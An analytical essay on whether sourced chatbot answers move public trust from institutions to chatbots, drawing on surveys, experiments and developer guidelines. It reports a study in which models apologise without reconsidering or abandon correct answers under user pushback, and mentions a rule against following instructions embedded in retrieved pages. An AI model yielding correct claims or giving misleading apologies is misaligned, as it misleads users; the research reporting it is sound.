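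The chatbot's advantage can shrink quickly when an answer depends on several pages. As a rough example, suppose its vetted pages are right 95% of the time and it reports a page faithfully 95% of the time. An answer that relays one page will be right about 90% of the time, which makes the chatbot a clear authority for someone who is right 70% of the time. If an answer depends on three pages and fails when any of them is wrong or misreported, the rate falls to about 74%, even before counting mistakes in how the chatbot joins them. That is barely an advantage for the same person, and by Jäger's definition the chatbot would probably no longer be an authority on that question. A service could help by marking the conclusions the chatbot has drawn itself, so that users know which answers to check with the office.

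## Does better sourcing move trust from institutions to the chatbot?

A chatbot that joins two official pages into one answer makes a claim of its own, but the reader sees the office's name beside it. After many such answers, the reader may come to rely on the chatbot more than on the office. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, list a transfer of epistemic authority among the risks of delegating thinking to AI. Trust transfer, the movement of trust from a cited source to the chatbot that cites it, is one way this could happen. The argument that better sourcing causes it has four steps:

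1. Good sources make a chatbot's answers more trusted.
2. Few readers open the sources.
3. So the trust settles on the chatbot, which selects the sources and words the answer.
4. That trust then extends to answers with no good source behind them.

There is good evidence for the second step and some for the first. The third and fourth are conjectures.

### Do good sources make answers more trusted?

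Citations raise trust slightly, and even random citations did so in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The experiments on citations did not compare reliable publishers with unreliable ones, so they support only the weaker claim that visible links make people trust answers more.

Better sources could also raise trust gradually, by making the answers more accurate. Suppose a tenant asks her council's chatbot about bin collections for a year, and the lorry comes on the days it gives. She would then trust the chatbot because of its record, even if she had never opened a link. A record of correct answers seems more likely to create lasting trust than links do, but nobody appears to have measured this effect over months of use.

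### Do readers open the sources?

When researchers record clicks, they find that most people don't open the sources. In surveys, people report opening them more often, though the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

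The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, but The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* treats it as a share of chatbot users. Only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is somewhat under half. NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report* (2026), an account of the findings by a Serbian journalists' association, puts it at 42% for people who use chatbots as their primary news source. The Decoder uses the 4% against Google, which argues in a legal dispute that people can check the sources of false claims in its AI summaries. That objection is still reasonable, because recorded click rates are far below the rates people report.

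The share of users who click through may also fall as chatbots spread, because the people who now use them for news follow it unusually closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the keenest news readers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

One reply is that visible sources can send readers back to institutions, and the survey gives this some support. Chatbot users who clicked through were less likely than search users to want more detail (51% against 59%), and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source. The citation works as intended for these readers, but they are a minority of a small group, so publishers still get far fewer regular visitors from chatbots than from search engines.

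### Does the trust settle on the chatbot?

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Someone who never opens the electoral office's page may still accept a date because the office's name is beside it, just as newspaper readers accept an unemployment figure because it comes from the statistics office. In that case trust stays with the institution, and it moves to the chatbot only if readers stop caring which source the chatbot used.

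Trust might move to the chatbot if people fail at source monitoring, which means remembering and evaluating where information came from. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that people need this ability to discount unreliable testimony. A person who gets 50 answers citing 30 publishers sees the chatbot's name 50 times and most of the publishers' names once or twice, so the chatbot is easier to remember as the source. This is a reasonable guess, but their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment on it.

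Some people already use chatbots to judge institutions. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who used chatbots for news had asked one how reliable a news source was. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. These people have made the chatbot the selector, as the third step predicts. However, they may have done so because they already distrusted their newspapers, not because the chatbot cited good ones.

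Readers also relied on people and tools to select information for them long before chatbots. Few people followed up an encyclopaedia's bibliography, pupils trusted a teacher without reading the research behind the lesson, and search users often took the first result to be the best. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that people have always used outside aids for memory and calculation, and that this often led to specialisation rather than decline. They think generative AI is different because it can search, filter, synthesise and present information in one interface, which leaves the reader fewer chances to evaluate each step.

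The older selectors also had checks that a chatbot may lack. An encyclopaedia gives every reader the same text, so one expert who spots a mistake can get it corrected for everyone. A school can discipline a teacher, and a search page leaves competing results visible. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, and usually nobody else reads it. So the comparison shows that trusting a selector is normal, but not that a chatbot's mistakes will be noticed as easily.

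### Does the trust extend to answers without good sources?

The comparison with encyclopaedias is weakest at the fourth step. Readers can see when an encyclopaedia has no article on rental deposits. But if the tenant asks the council's chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and the council has no page about this, the chatbot may answer from its training in the same tone as before.

No experiment seems to have tested whether good sourcing on some questions makes people accept unsourced answers to others. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people readily followed wrong AI advice about films, but the experiments don't show that earlier, well-sourced answers were the reason.

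Another reply is that trust does move to the chatbot, but that this is no loss because a reliable system deserves trust. That is right for the questions its sources cover. Whether users gain overall depends on how often they ask about other things. Suppose better sources cut the chatbot's error rate on covered questions from 25% to 10%, while its error rate on uncovered questions stays at 40%. Suppose also that as the tenant's trust grows, she checks one answer in ten instead of one in four, and that she catches every mistake in the answers she checks. The table shows how many wrong answers she would miss per 100 questions.

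| Questions asked | Missed errors with the old sources | Missed errors with better sources |
|---|---|---|
| 80 covered, 20 uncovered | 21 | 14 |
| 20 covered, 80 uncovered | 28 | 31 |

In the first row, she is better off even though she checks less. In the second, the better sources leave her slightly worse off, because they help with few of her questions and make her less careful about the rest. The figures are invented, but a council could estimate the real mix of questions from its chatbot's logs. It could also have the chatbot decline uncovered questions, or mark its answers to them as unsourced, which would give users a reason to check those answers.

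### The dilemma of the direct answer

A single answer is convenient but hides the alternatives. Potthast, Hagen and Stein described this trade-off in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They trace how search engines went from listing pages that match a query, to recommending a single source, to displaying an answer taken from that source. Users seem to prefer direct answers, but Potthast and colleagues argue that the drawbacks for both users and search engine developers are greater than they first appear.

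The Guardian's *The chatbot optimisation game* argues that a person who gets a single answer from a chatbot, with no alternatives, will probably accept it and never learn that anyone disagrees. Publishers can also lose visitors, because even a low-ranked search result gets some visits, whereas a chatbot names four or five sites and the others get almost none.

Vetting a chatbot's sources improves the single answer it gives, but it can also remove the pages that disagree with that answer. This matters little when a voter asks for a registration deadline, since any other date is wrong, but a voter who asks whether joining the EU would help Icelandic fishing towns needs to know what the disagreement is about.

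The chatbot could describe the main positions and cite a source for each. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to also explain why a debate exists, for example because data are missing or because experts interpret the same data differently. They also want the systems to recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus, even when a fringe group loudly disagrees. They admit that some users will find the extra perspectives unhelpful or pedantic.

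Users can also ask the chatbot for other views. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute survey, reported by 42% of users. But users have to suspect that another view exists before they ask for it, and the same chatbot then determines which one they see.

### What surveys show about trust

If trust were moving from institutions to chatbots on a large scale, surveys should show trust in chatbots rising as trust in institutions falls. Three recent surveys covered both. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in many countries about news. In the United States, GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a November 2025 poll of 1,501 adults by Proof Strategies, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* describes a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026.

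| Survey | Trust in AI | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | 20% trust news from chatbots | 37% trust most news most of the time |
| Proof Strategies | 37% trust AI searches to provide reliable information | 51% trust information from local TV, 47% from local newspapers, 31% from the US government |
| AP-NORC | 9% are extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable | 11% to 18% have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information, depending on the subject |

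Respondents trust news organisations more than AI in both surveys that include them. They trust the US government less than AI in one survey and slightly more in the other. The two American figures for AI, 37% and 9%, differ so much mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. Many people who would say they trust AI searches would not call themselves very confident. AP-NORC also worded its questions about AI and the government differently, so the small gap between the two results means little.

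AP-NORC found that trust in federal information had fallen since 2024 on all six subjects it reports. On health care it fell from 26% to 16%, and on elections and politics from 22% to 13%. Over roughly the same period, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These figures don't show that the lost trust went to chatbots. Very few people have high confidence in AI, and a new administration took office in January 2025, which is a more obvious reason for opinions about government information to change.

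In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using a chatbot may increase trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute leans toward the second explanation, because getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, whereas people often come across news on social media by accident.

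People's habits have changed less than one might expect from the growth in chatbot use. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 7% of US adults relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news, and 57% did not use it for news at all (Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026)). For health information, 73% turned to doctors and 16% to chatbots, according to another Gallup report covered in TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* (2026). There seem to be no comparable figures for teachers.

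None of these surveys follows the same people over time, and no other study appears to have done so for trust in chatbots and institutions. Repeated surveys compare only totals. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) shows that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year, but not whether the new users came to trust their newspapers less. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could in principle compare one person's answers across years, though changes in the questions would make this harder. For example, chatbots were an option in Pew's 2025 survey but not in its 2018 one, and Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* quotes Pew's warning about comparing the two.

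Testing trust transfer directly would require an experiment as well as a panel. Researchers could randomly assign people to use one of two versions of a chatbot for several weeks, one that answers from vetted pages and one that searches the open web. Both versions would then give the same unsourced answers to new questions, and half of those answers would be wrong. If people who had used the vetted version accepted more of the wrong answers, that would support the fourth step. Asking everyone before and after the experiment how much they trusted the cited institutions would test the third step.

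### Distrust of people

People might also come to trust chatbots for reasons unrelated to good sources. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. Trust transfer depends on users trusting the institutions a chatbot cites, whereas deferred trust would increase trust in the chatbot most among people who trust others least.

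The participants were 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university. Each student read 30 situations, such as wanting to know the year of the light bulb's invention or wanting revenge on someone, and for each one chose a guide from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Students chose the adult 35% of the time, the chatbot 28% and the peer 25%. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose the chatbot 74% of the time.

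The researchers then trained statistical models to predict which students would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students who reported less trust in adults, peers and priests were more likely to choose it, but the predictions were weak. The three models scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure, the chance that a model ranks a random student who chose AI above a random student who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

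Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise a different measure, average precision, on which the models scored 0.86 to 0.88. These scores are less impressive than they look, because average precision is high whenever most people make the choice in question. The other published figures imply that about 80% of the students chose AI in each of these situations, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.80.

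The study measured everything only once, so it cannot show that distrust came first. Students can also choose a chatbot to look up a date without distrusting anybody. Most importantly for trust transfer, the study compared AI with people the students might know and did not include a library, an official website or a newspaper as options, so it does not show how students would choose between AI and an institution.

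### When the user disagrees

Where a doubtful user looks next depends partly on how the chatbot responds. It can repeat its claim, back down, or refer the user to a document or a professional. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) classifies these responses and distinguishes six kinds of challenge from users. A user may question whether the claim is true, what evidence supports it, or whether it fits established knowledge. A user may also question whether the model is competent, whether it has any right to advise, or whether its advice could do harm.

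They describe each reply in four layers.

| Layer | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| What happens to the claim | Maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced |
| Who has the authority | The model, an outside expert or source, or the user |
| How the reply treats the user | Validates, stays neutral or resists |
| What supports the reply | Bare assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority, or a named source |

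The layers distinguish between replies that a test of whether the model changed its answer would treat as the same. For example, a model can apologise for saying that London is the capital of the UK and then say it again.

The researchers wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and politics, divided equally between facts, explanations and advice. They combined these with suitable challenges in mild, medium and strong wording to make 2,310 scenarios. Fourteen models answered the questions and then responded to the challenges, producing 32,340 replies. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the fourteen, labelled all the replies.

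The models kept their claim in 65% of replies and validated the user in 85%. About a third of replies contained an apology, and the model still kept its claim in 59% of those. Alnasser and colleagues worry that users will take the apology as a sign that the model has corrected itself, and so accept an answer it never reconsidered. This is plausible but untested, since no users took part.

The second layer is the most relevant to trust in institutions. When users challenged advice, 28% of replies deferred to an outside expert or source, often by recommending a doctor or lawyer. The share was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice, but only 6% for factual questions and 3% for explanations. Chatbots therefore often send doubtful users back to a profession when there is an obvious one, but rarely do so when the dispute is about a fact. Only 12% of all replies named a specific source.

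That low figure may not apply to a chatbot that can retrieve vetted documents, because the models in this test had no retrieval and so couldn't quote a source. If a user challenged a claim, a chatbot with retrieval could quote the passage behind it, and the user could then dispute the source instead of the chatbot.

When a model abandoned its first answer to a factual question, it was usually giving up a correct one, since about 96% of those answers were correct. Across all questions, the share of replies in which a model abandoned its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small, older DeepSeek model. Capability alone did not explain the differences between models.

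The labels for what happened to the claim are less certain than the others. The labelling model and a human expert agreed on 71% of them, and they disagreed mostly because it is hard to say how far a softened claim has changed. Each conversation ended after one challenge, and the challenges came from templates that contained no new evidence. Real users sometimes have evidence, and a good chatbot should then change its answer.

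### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not change their stance just to agree with a user. On disputed subjects, they should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and make clear how much support each has. They should also treat a retrieved page as information rather than instructions, so a chatbot should not recommend a website just because the page contains an instruction to do so.

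The Model Spec forbids models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda. Its most specific guidance on dependence concerns emotional reliance, where models should support users' connections to the wider world.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 deals more directly with reliance on AI for information. In it, Anthropic asks that trust depend on reliability, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to use judgment about sources, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool and being sceptical of low-quality websites.

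Both documents state aims, but neither includes a ranking of publishers or a measure of excessive reliance. GPT-5.2's tendency to stick to its claims is consistent with OpenAI's rule, but the test by Alnasser and colleagues cannot show that the rule caused it. A public service that builds on one of these models still has to decide which sources to prefer and when the chatbot should send people elsewhere.

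### A proposal from Google DeepMind

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argued more broadly that AI systems should earn trust through demonstrated competence, answers that others can check and refute, and the habits of a good inquirer. They proposed supporting this with records of where information came from and protected collections of human knowledge. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

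Competence is the best-tested part. Marchal and colleagues want models to meet agreed standards in a subject before they are widely used, including in tests where experts try to make them fail. A model should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also keep up with events, so that news of a new pope changes what it says about the Catholic Church's views. Existing tests cover part of this. For example, the British government has published accuracy figures for GOV.UK Chat. But Marchal and colleagues note that most tests of factual accuracy still use fixed questions with fixed answers, which cannot show whether a model keeps up with events.

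To make an answer refutable, the system would show its evidence, how it vetted the sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting ones, and what would change its conclusion. A chatbot might say that the registration deadline is 1 March according to the electoral office's January notice, and that a later notice would override this. Kim and colleagues' experiment only partly supports this approach. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, but explanations made them less likely to do so, so a longer account of the reasoning could do harm. It seems that no one has tested whether people benefit from being told what would overturn an answer.

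Another technical obstacle is that the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to trace the real process inside a model, but acknowledge that the methods may not work on the largest ones. Until then, a user can check a quoted passage more reliably than a model's account of why it chose that passage.

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to be truthful, humble about the limits of their knowledge, and willing to revise a belief. Evrópuvefur's chatbot showed some humility when it worked from a closed archive and was told to admit gaps. Willingness to revise is harder to score, because the right response depends on whether the user is right. Marchal and colleagues also want systems to support people's thinking instead of replacing it, for example by asking a user what she thinks of an essay's structure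 before offering to write it. They concede that this can conflict with being immediately helpful.

Provenance records would use digital signatures to show who created a piece of content, with which tools and on whose authority. AI agents would carry credentials naming their developer and model, and would log what they asked one another. Tools for marking AI-generated content already exist, but Marchal and colleagues say these are not enough for answers that pass through several systems. Even a complete record would not show that a claim is true, since the Pravda network could sign every article it publishes. Signatures would help against impersonation, because a fake page posing as the electoral office would lack the office's signature. The scheme also needs wide adoption, because readers might distrust honest but unsigned pages if only some publishers signed theirs.

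The knowledge sanctuaries most closely resemble the chatbots that schools and public services already run. Evrópuvefur's archive is a small example, with good answers but large gaps. A sanctuary shared by many institutions could cover much more, but nobody appears to have built and tested one on that scale.

Such a collection would improve the answers but would not ensure that its makers got the credit. Marchal and colleagues suggest visual markers that would help, such as one for statements based on peer-reviewed consensus and another for statements drawn from blogs. A library could add its name to the marker and ask readers a week later where they had learned the fact. If most of them named the chatbot, the marker would have failed to make them remember the library as the source, even if every answer had been correct.
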